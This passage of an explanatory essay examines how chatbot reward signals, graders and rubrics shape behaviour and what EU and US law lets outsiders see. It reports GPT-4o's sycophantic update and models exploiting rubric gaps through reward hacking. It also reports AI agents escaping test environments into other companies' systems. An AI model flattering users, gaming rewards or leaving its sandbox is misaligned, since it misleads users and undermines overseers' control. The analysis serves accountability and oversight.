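Knox and colleagues could check driving rewards because they read the actual formulas used to score the cars. With a chatbot, the public usually gets a document about how the model should behave, while the developer works out the scores in private. A reader can therefore approve of the whole document and still be wrong about what the model is rewarded for.

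### From the document to the chatbot

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. One example in it is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the model should write the plan and not ask the user to justify selling tobacco. Training a model to do this generally takes five steps:

1. The developer writes down a principle, in this case to assume that users mean well.
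2. It turns the principle into a rubric, or into instructions for a grader.
3. The grader scores sample answers, and the developer combines these scores with others, such as one for accuracy.
4. Training makes answers with high totals more likely.
5. The model answers the public, often on requests that never came up in training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that went wrong, describes scoring answers with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users, so agreement with the Spec is only one influence on the total score.

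| Step | What OpenAI's accounts include | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The Model Spec, with sample requests and good and bad answers | Some internal policy distinctions |
| Grader instructions | The broad questions that the reward signals cover | The instructions |
| Scores | A statement that the signals' relative weights shape behaviour | The weights |
| Training | An outline of the method | The exact recipe |
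| Behaviour | A test suite, and compliance results for each section of the Spec | Rare situations that only come up in heavy use |

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't always match the Spec. It calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people to read and debate, and the document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI says models may depart from the Spec because training lags behind a new version, teaches something unintended, or misses unusual situations. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, like the CoinRun agents that appeared to be pursuing the coin. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test suite OpenAI released to track such departures.

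Some passages in the Spec are promises about training. For example, OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Readers can't check that promise from the Spec alone, because they would need the list of reward signals and their weights.

Anthropic's best-known account of training on a constitution concerns an older, shorter list of principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method. A copy of the model criticises an answer against one randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. Later, a model compares two answers, again using one random principle, and the result is used in reinforcement learning. One comparison might therefore depend on privacy and the next on helpfulness, and the list doesn't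 show which should take priority when both matter. Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026, and readers can't learn from the older account how the company trains on it.

Less public documentation is available for Google. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, and considered OpenAI's Spec the only detailed specification available to the public. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, cite a constitution for Anthropic and a specification for OpenAI, but only safety filters for Google. They write that the choices behind all three are often opaque and get too little public scrutiny.

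### A reward signal outside the document

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so a user who relied on that document would have expected the opposite.

OpenAI explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some made-up numbers show how that can happen:

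| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if weighted 80/20 | Total if weighted 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training would favour the candid answer under the first weighting and the flattering one under the second, even though the main signal still scores flattery lower and the Spec has not changed. In this example, the order reverses once the main signal's share falls below 62.5%. A reader could calculate that threshold from the signals and weights, but not from the Spec alone.

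The cause is less certain than the example suggests, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The case shows that changes in training can make a model's behavior depart from a document that hasn't changed, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

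*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first statement, says that the company uses such ratings to teach its models how to apply its principles. If OpenAI's later explanation is right, those ratings helped to undermine one of the principles.

OpenAI's own checks missed the problem. The update did well on its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

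Outsiders might have helped if they had known about the new thumbs-up signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. He was objecting to a specific part of how the system scores conduct, but he did so after the release, once OpenAI had named the signal. OpenAI admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but it did not promise to list the reward signals.

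OpenAI leaves training details out of the Spec because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. That is sensible for a statement of goals. But in April 2025 the training changed and the model's actual behaviour changed with it, even though the desired behaviour had not. Someone who wants to know what steers the model therefore needs the training details as well.

### When two principles conflict

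Even if developers trained only on their published principles, someone would have to decide which principle takes priority when two conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges (*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025).

In an example adapted from theirs, a user has a headache and the candidate answers are "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". Each principle gets +1 if it favours the aspirin, −1 if it favours the doctor and 0 if it favours neither:

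| Principle | Favours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Be helpful | Aspirin | +1 |
| Refer to experts | Doctor | −1 |
| Avoid harm | Neither | 0 |

Two principles conflict if their values multiply to −1, as the first two do here. If no principles conflict and at least one value is not 0, there is a consensus. If every value is 0, the principles give no guidance.

An annotator who chooses the answer that suggests a doctor puts "refer to experts" above "be helpful", and an annotator who chooses the one that suggests aspirin does the reverse. Neither breaks a rule, but a pattern appears over many such choices. Buyl and colleagues give each principle a priority weight, which they fit with the formula that developers use to learn rewards from pairwise comparisons. If "refer to experts" wins 70 of 100 conflicts with "be helpful", its weight is 0.85 higher. Together, the weights rank the principles, and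 the model learns from this ranking even though the developer never wrote it down or published it.

Buyl and colleagues estimated such rankings for two public collections of human preferences about safe answers, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from an earlier public consultation and had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favours. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs of answers. In its summary, *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior*, Harvard SEAS writes that principles "frequently conflict", a slightly stronger claim than these figures support.

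When there was a consensus among the principles, annotators chose the other answer in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs. In the PKU data, they did so in 14.4% of pairs when giving a general preference and 20.0% when judging helpfulness alone. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that seems too harsh, because the annotators had never seen the 21 principles and Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which answer a principle favours, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The figures are better evidence that principles written afterwards are a poor guide to what a model learns from the data.

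The human annotators also ranked the principles differently from the models. The next table gives the share of principle pairs that each model ranked in the opposite order from the annotators. A random ranking would reverse about 50% of the pairs.

| Ranking compared with the annotators' | Anthropic's data | PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the data (Llama-3 8B) | 14.3% | 15.9% |
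| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before training with a reward model | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after training with a reward model | 71.2% | 51.9% |

For Anthropic's data, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful and protecting free speech, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 tended to rank supporting democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top.

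The last two rows matter most for readable rewards. The reward model learned a ranking fairly close to the annotators', but training did not bring the language model's ranking any closer to the reward model's. A regulator who had somehow read the reward model correctly would still have been wrong about the language model's priorities. However, the researchers only asked the language models to choose between two answers. They did not study the answers the models wrote themselves, which may reflect different priorities.

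Developers can settle some conflicts in advance. The Model Spec gives each rule and instruction a level of authority. If a user asks the model to roast them, the request overrides a default against abuse, but a request for help making a bomb can't override a safety rule. When two principles on the same level conflict, someone still has to weigh them, and OpenAI offers lists of considerations and a fairly small number of examples for such cases.

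### Graders who read the same rule differently

Graders can also disagree about what a single rule requires. Zhang and colleagues gave three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the complete Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the answers, which is modest given that two graders flagging answers at random at those rates would agree on about 51%. The closest pair, o3 and Gemini, agreed on 76.8%.

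Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the Spec, not to carelessness. These are three of their cases:

- A parent wants a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model writes one. For o3 this complied, since the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate.
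- A user asks how a bank's loan algorithm works, and the model gives a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted this, but o3 wanted a disclaimer about financial advice.
- A user wants a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declines. Gemini thought it was right to push back. Claude thought it should have agreed, because the Spec lets users transform their own material.

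No grader was consistently the strictest, so a developer who replaced one with another would change the reward in ways a reader of the Spec could hardly predict.

How the graders' verdicts are combined matters even more. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five of OpenAI's models failed to comply with the Spec on the same request. Among the requests that divided those models most, this happened in 9.7% of cases when two of the three graders had to object to an answer and in 49.4% when one objection was enough, even though the answers and the Spec were the same.

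These results overstate the problem for everyday use because the researchers generated requests that force a choice between two values and focused on those where models differed. In a random sample of the generated requests, all five models passed 76.1% of the time. Several of the researchers have ties to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but they published the graders' reasoning in enough detail for readers to judge the examples themselves.

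He and colleagues used real conversations instead. They turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into separate rules and asked five openly available models whether the answers complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

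One dissenter out of five is a low bar for disagreement, and He et al. probably raised the numbers by rewording the principles. Anthropic wrote them for choosing the better of two answers, and He et al. turned them into requirements for a single answer. For example, "choose the response that most supports freedom" became "your response must support freedom". A comparison can still make sense when neither answer has much to do with freedom, but it is unclear whether a soup recipe meets a requirement to support it.

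Their remedy comes from law. Courts use canons of interpretation, which are conventions for reading unclear texts, and He and colleagues added instructions based on 12 of these to the graders' prompts. One asked for a narrow reading that stays close to the words, and another for a broad reading that follows the rule's purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

disagreement = −sum over verdicts of [share of graders × log₂(share of graders)]

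With two possible verdicts, the result is 0 if all five graders agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, graders with no instruction disagreed the most or nearly the most. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit. Rewriting unclear rules also made graders more consistent.

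A developer could make the document a better guide to the scores for outside readers by publishing one extra sentence ("read these rules narrowly"). But five graders can agree on a reading that no user would accept. Without such an instruction, all five models in this experiment leaned towards broad readings.

### Good scores for bad answers

A model can also satisfy every published criterion and still give a bad answer. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that a language model wrote for a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only whether the answer names the right city, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

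The reward in their setup is the share of criteria that an answer meets. If the rubric has one criterion, the Paris answer scores 1/1. Adding a second criterion about the city's location lowers the same answer's score to 1/2. Vague criteria cause the same problem as missing ones. If a rubric asks for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct definition contains, a wrong one can get full marks.

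Shan and Shao compare exploiting such gaps during training to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of one rubric rather than the quality the rubric is meant to measure.

Yang and colleagues try to find gaps in the rubric before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets the whole rubric but contains a serious defect, and an independent judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of paired answers, rubrics written in one go identified the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 77.1% for the revised rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Models trained on the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

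These attacks show that the gaps exist, but they used a model to write bad answers deliberately. Yang and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) for evidence that models find such gaps on their own during training. Yang and colleagues' own results on trained models are consistent with this, though a better rubric could also help by describing good answers more fully.

Closing gaps can make the criteria harder for people to read, because each repair may add a criterion or make one more detailed, and people already struggle with long lists. But the method requires each criterion to test one thing and include the facts needed to judge it, which should suit a lawyer better than "be accurate".

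### Could lawyers read the document anyway?

Lawyers have a good reply to much of this, which is that courts also apply vague and conflicting rules, and nobody concludes that statutes are useless. Lawyers advise clients every day on what counts as "reasonable", a word at least as vague as "harmful". Buyl and colleagues accept that any system of rules needs some discretion. OpenAI also makes the comparison, noting that a written constitution can't anticipate every case and that real systems of government also need rulings and clarifications.

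In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers say this violated the Spec's instruction to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and they cite the tobacco business plan as a precedent. A lawyer defending the refusal could argue that a business plan can be entirely truthful, whereas this essay would have to mislead. A lawyer on the other side could reply that the user had asked for an argument, not for the model's opinion.

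Both lawyers would know how to argue the point despite the openness of the text, but they couldn't find out how OpenAI's graders had decided similar cases. They also couldn't appeal the decision, and no ruling in their case would bind the next grader.

He and colleagues list ways legal systems constrain interpretation. Courts follow earlier decisions, higher courts review lower ones, and some laws take precedence over others. Legislatures and agencies leave records of why they chose their words. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone. The researchers find that AI training mostly lacks equivalents. A developer would have to publish at least three things before lawyers could read its model specification as they read statutes.

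**Precedents** would be actual requests and answers with the scores they received. The examples in the Model Spec are a start, but OpenAI wrote them to clarify distinctions and deliberately includes only a few. A lawyer learns more from decisions that could have gone either way. The precedents would also have to bind the grader, for example by being part of its instructions. Otherwise the grader's next version could score similar answers differently. Kolt and colleagues describe early research on collections of past decisions that guide a model in new cases.

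**Weights.** Lawyers know that a constitution overrides a statute. The Spec's levels of authority work similarly, but they don't cover signals from outside the document, such as user ratings. Developers may not know what weights their annotators apply in practice, but they could estimate them with the method of Buyl and colleagues and publish the result.

A court explains in its judgment why one side won, so the losing side can challenge the explanation. Graders can also give written reasons, as the three in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did. A model's stated reason may not be what determined its score, so a developer should test whether scores change when the stated reason no longer applies. Drafting records would also help. Yang and colleagues' method already stores every attack on a rubric and the revision that followed, so a lawyer who wondered why a criterion was oddly worded could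 look up the bad answer that prompted it.

The exact instructions and the name of the grading model belong with these. Shan and Shao point out that a rubric's wording and layout can affect the scores, and different models apply the same rule differently. Someone who has the rubric but doesn't know which model is grading can't be sure how its rules will be applied.

Scale is the main practical difference. A court may spend months on one case, while a grader scores vast numbers of answers during training. Buyl and colleagues warn that a questionable interpretation can spread to millions of conversations before anyone reviews it. Nobody could read every decision, but reviewers would not need to if a developer ran several graders on the same answers and published a random sample, along with the cases on which the graders disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found their disputed cases in much the same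 way, without access to OpenAI's training.

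## What does the law entitle regulators, lawyers and users to see?

Outsiders can see the weights and past rulings behind a chatbot's scores only if the developer publishes them or a law makes the developer hand them over. The main European laws on AI give the public no general right to read a reward function. The European Commission can demand a description of what a model is trained for, and probably more. Someone turned down by an automated system can demand an explanation of that decision, and a user of an online platform can find out roughly why certain posts appear in a feed.

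The laws that matter most are the EU's AI Act, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Digital Services Act. Some American states have also passed laws on the most powerful AI models.

| Rule | Who can use it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53: general-purpose models | The Commission and national authorities | A summary of the reward |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92: further requests and evaluations | The Commission | Possibly the reward itself |
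| AI Act, Annex IV: high-risk systems | Authorities, under rules due in December 2027 | A summary |
| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to an automated decision | Effects: how their data led to the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain high-risk systems | Effects |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Users of online platforms | A summary of how the platform ranks content |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Neither; they cover safety plans and incidents |

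### What regulators can demand

A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. Its developer must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models. *Article 53*, the Commission's online copy of the current law, doesn't require the developer to publish it.

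The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires the documentation to include, where applicable, "what the model is designed to optimise for" and "the relevance of the different parameters". This is about as close as the Act comes to mentioning a reward function.

How much a developer has to reveal depends partly on what "parameters" means. A regulator could argue that the weights of the different reward signals are parameters and that the developer must explain them. But the word can also mean the numbers inside a neural network, and the annex uses it that way a few lines earlier, where it refers to the number of parameters.

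In practice, many developers will answer on the standard form that *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides for companies that sign a voluntary code. One box is for describing the stages of training, the methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, with a recommended length of 400 words. Another is for explaining the design choices in 200 words.

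The form's sample answer describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" to align it with human values and make it more useful. A regulator would learn that the reward came from people's preferences, but not whose they were or what the reward favours. Both reward models that Sodhi and colleagues studied would fit this description, although one favoured a confident tone and the other penalised invented details. The full table from Gaebler and colleagues wouldn't fit in the box, because its 89 criteria would take 445 words at four words and a number each.

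The annex requires a "detailed description" but the form requires only a "general description", so the Commission could decide that a completed form is not detailed enough. Oliver and Bommasani state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the documentation duty.

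Companies that build products on a model do not automatically receive the training description. They can ask for additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but trade secrets limit what they get. Signatories normally have 14 days to provide it. Authorities can request only the items they strictly need, and must keep them confidential. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. If a developer adds a signal based on user ratings, a regulator could compare the descriptions from before and after, provided they are specific enough to show the change.

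Article 53 exempts some open-source models from this duty. For a model to qualify, its developer must allow anyone to use and modify it, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The conditions don't include publishing the reward function, so outsiders can download and test such a model without learning what its developer trained it to do. The exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

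Signatories with models in that top category also have to describe how they intend the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief, explains that the description should cover the model's principles, how it should prioritise them and which topics it should refuse, where these could significantly affect systemic risk. To find omissions, GovAI suggests looking at the developer's advertising, safety framework and report on the model. The list of reward signals would be a more direct check. If the list included user ratings but the description didn't mention them, an official could ask why.

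### Could the Commission ask for the reward itself?

The Commission can request more than the form covers. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether a developer is complying with the Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and it can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

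A request could therefore cover the full list of reward signals and their weights, but the Commission would have to link them to one of the developer's duties. That may be difficult, because the Act has no general rule that rewards must be fair or sensible. The link is probably easiest to make for a model with systemic risks, because its developer has to address dangers that include harmful manipulation, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. A signal that rewards flattery seems relevant to manipulation, though a developer could reply that a flattering chatbot is a nuisance rather than a large-scale harm.

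If written answers are not enough, or if the AI Office is investigating systemic risks, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access by technical means, "including source code". This is the Act's strongest route to an audit of a general-purpose model, but it may not reach the reward model. Article 92 describes access to the model, and a reward model is usually a separate network that the developer uses in training and never releases. A developer could argue that the Commission's access ends with the finished model. The Commission could reply that training code is also source code, and that experts can't find the cause of unwanted behavior without it. With access only to the finished model, the experts could test the reward's effects on behavior but couldn't examine the reward itself.

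These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August and describes two sets. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The second, sent to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, covered those summaries and copyright. The Commission didn't name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

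On 6 November, the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, said it wanted to know how many incidents had happened and how many were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that the Commission is asking which models were involved.

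These accounts do not list reward functions among the subjects covered. Rewards may have come up under safety, since the accounts give topics rather than every question. They would be a natural follow-up in the November inquiry, because an agent that earns points only for completing a task, and loses none for leaving its test environment, has a reason to leave if doing so helps it complete the task.

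Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies don't always know what their agents are doing. A regulator that relies on a developer's 400-word account of its rewards has a similar problem, because the developer may not know every behaviour those rewards encourage. OpenAI, for instance, released its sycophantic update before it understood how the new signals would affect the model.

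Outside experts and the public can prompt the Commission to act. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists, a complaints tool and a separate tool for whistleblowers. Under the European Commission's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025), the panel can ask the Commission to request information and share it, but only as far as the panel's work requires and with regard for trade secrets. An ordinary user would have to suspect that a developer was training on a signal missing from its documentation before complaining about it. An employee who knew about the signal could tell the AI Office, which could then request it specifically.

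### High-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to assess job applicants or decide who gets credit. Like the rules for general-purpose models, Annex IV requires developers to document what the system is designed to optimise for, but it goes further. Developers must also describe the system's general logic, explain trade-offs they made to meet the Act's technical requirements, and say why their performance measures are appropriate. A regulator could use these descriptions to ask why a recruitment system's reward counts speed and not fairness between applicants.

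Help Net Security reports that amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The neighbourhood that shares a power plant might never benefit from these rules. The Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, but a program that decides when a household should buy power may not be one. If it isn't, the operator could withhold the argument graph.

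### What affected people and their lawyers can demand

The strongest right for people affected by automated decisions comes from the GDPR. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 22 generally also gives them the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

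The leading case on what this information must include is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found she couldn't afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, but the assessment the phone company received had led it to reject her.

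To see how such a mismatch could arise, suppose an agency scores people from 0 to 100 on three factors and rejects anyone whose weighted total is below 50. The customer scores 90 for age, 80 for gender and 20 for address. These numbers are made up because the judgment doesn't give the real scores or weights.

| | Age (90) | Gender (80) | Address (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as the agency describes them | 30 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 63, accepted |
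| Weights of 10%, 10% and 80%, as actually used | 9 | 8 | 16 | 33, rejected |

Someone with only the description would think the rejection was a mistake. They would need the real weights to see that it depended on her address, and she might well want to challenge that.

An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

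The EU court, by contrast, noted that translations of the GDPR describe the information variously as useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and concluded that it should be all of these. The right exists to let people contest decisions, and the court reasoned that nobody can do that properly without understanding the grounds. CK was therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

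Sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. In the made-up example, the company would explain that an address score of 42 would have been enough for a contract.

This supports people who want readable rewards, since a company can't satisfy the law by handing over something its customers don't understand. It also favours explanations that match the real system. Sodhi and colleagues found a rubric that agreed with one reward model three times out of four, but a description with that level of agreement doesn't reliably show what the system applied in a particular case. A company should also use the system itself to calculate how different data would change the result. In the wine experiment by Bin Rawshan and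 colleagues, a decision tree that imitated the network well was still a poor guide to what would change the network's answer.

The judgment is less helpful to a lawyer who wants the exact rule, because the judges cited official guidelines under which a company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Telling CK that an address score of 42 would have been enough explains the result, but doesn't reveal that address counts for 80% of everyone's score. A small decision tree could solve this problem because it can be the actual rule and still be easy to follow. If a company used one and marked the customer's path through it, her lawyer would see both the rule and how it led to her result.

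### How courts weigh trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold more information. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A chatbot developer's reward weights would probably qualify, but a rubric that the developer has already published would not.

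The EU court ruled that a company can't withhold information from a person just by calling it a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret, and the EU court ruled this blanket exclusion unlawful.

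The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. AJAR's scores raise this problem because they use neighbourhood averages. If the GDPR applied to the decision, a court could look at the neighbours' figures, check the calculation and tell the resident whether the average was right, without revealing how much each neighbour used.

This is slow and expensive for a single household. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the EU court did not explain what that ruling required until February 2025, more than five years later. The EU court's decision still did not settle her case, because the national court has to apply it to the dispute (EU court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

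### Does the right to an explanation reach the reward?

Unlike the system in CK's case, which scored a person, a reward function scores an AI system. Suppose a bank trains a lending program with a reward of 1 for each loan that a customer repays and −5 for each default. If the program turns down an applicant, she is entitled to know how its trained policy used her income and address to reach that result. The −5 penalty explains why the program became so cautious, but the program didn't use it directly in deciding her application.

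Her lawyer could argue that the −5 is one of the "principles" behind the decision, because the program would have accepted her if the penalty had been 2. The bank could reply that the judgment covers only the principles applied to her data, and that the reward was applied to the program during training. The bank's reading seems closer to the wording of the judgment, which doesn't discuss how the scoring system was trained.

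The remedy is also narrow. A bank employee who reviews the refusal may reverse it without changing the reward, so the program would go on refusing similar applicants. To contest the reward itself, the applicant would need the bank to reconsider the −5 for everyone.

Most chatbot conversations fall outside this right. For example, a user who receives flattering advice about a poem hasn't been subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, even if a badly designed reward encouraged the flattery.

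Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision seriously affects someone. That person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it could help a job applicant whose low score influenced a human recruiter. But the organisation that uses a system often didn't train it and may know nothing about its reward function.

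Article 13 partly addresses that problem by requiring developers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the results. This information covers instructions, capabilities and limitations, but the article gives affected people no right to it. The amendments postponed Article 13 along with other high-risk rules, and Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so neither is likely to help many people before December 2027. Article 86 also excludes high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, including electricity supply, so households in the power-plant example would have no claim under it even if their system counted as high-risk.

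### What users can read

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for users. Users can read this explanation before any decision has gone against them. It must set out, in plain language, the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can change the criteria, the platform must tell them how.

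The article doesn't require exact weights. A platform could write that it favours posts that people are likely to discuss, without disclosing that a predicted comment counts for ten times as much as a predicted like. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* points out that ranking posts by expected likes has very different effects from ranking them by expected long comments. A user who reads only "we consider how people interact with posts" can't tell which the platform does.

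The ranking rule may also differ from the reward. A platform might rank posts by predicted comments but train its system on how long people stay. An accurate account of the ranking might not mention time spent.

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks, among other things, whether they meet their Article 27 duty to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems. To judge whether the published parameters are accurate, an auditor has to compare them with how the system ranks posts. Users can't make that comparison, and the AI Act requires no equivalent yearly check on a chatbot developer's account of its rewards.

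### Safety laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that covers its intended uses and summarises their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

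New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither it nor SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how it scores answers in training. A reward that favours flattery would in most cases fall well short of a catastrophic risk, so it would probably not appear in these reports. SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

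The reports that SB 53 requires must state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. Even in an audit, the auditor would examine the reward function only if the audit's scope included it. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model would help with biological weapons, an auditor checking that promise needs the test results, not the reward function. If the developer also promises to review every new reward signal before training, the auditor would have to ask for the list of signals and the record of each review. A lawmaker who wants reward functions audited could therefore start by requiring developers to make that second promise.

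### Reward Reports

The reports that Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues propose in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* ask for much of what these laws leave out. No law described above requires one. The form has six sections, and these are the questions that matter most to someone who wants to contest a reward:

| Subject | What the developer should explain |
|---|---|
| Contents of the reward | Which measures it includes, why the designers chose them and where they came from |
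| Weighting | How the designers scaled several terms to combine them |
| Measures left out | What else overseers should watch, and why it isn't in the reward |
| Known failures | Past cases of reward hacking in the same field, and how this system avoids them |
| Stakeholders | Whose interests the system affects, and what part they will have in later reports |
| Recourse | Whether users can contest the system's decisions, and how |
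| Revisions | When the developer will update the report, what would prompt an earlier update and what has changed |

The question about weighting is more specific than anything on the EU form. A developer who answered it fully would have to explain, for example, how it balanced helpfulness against safety and how it chose that balance. The question about measures left out is useful because it requires designers to name missing rules, which readers find hard to notice, as with the cart's position in Kalra and Brown's tree.

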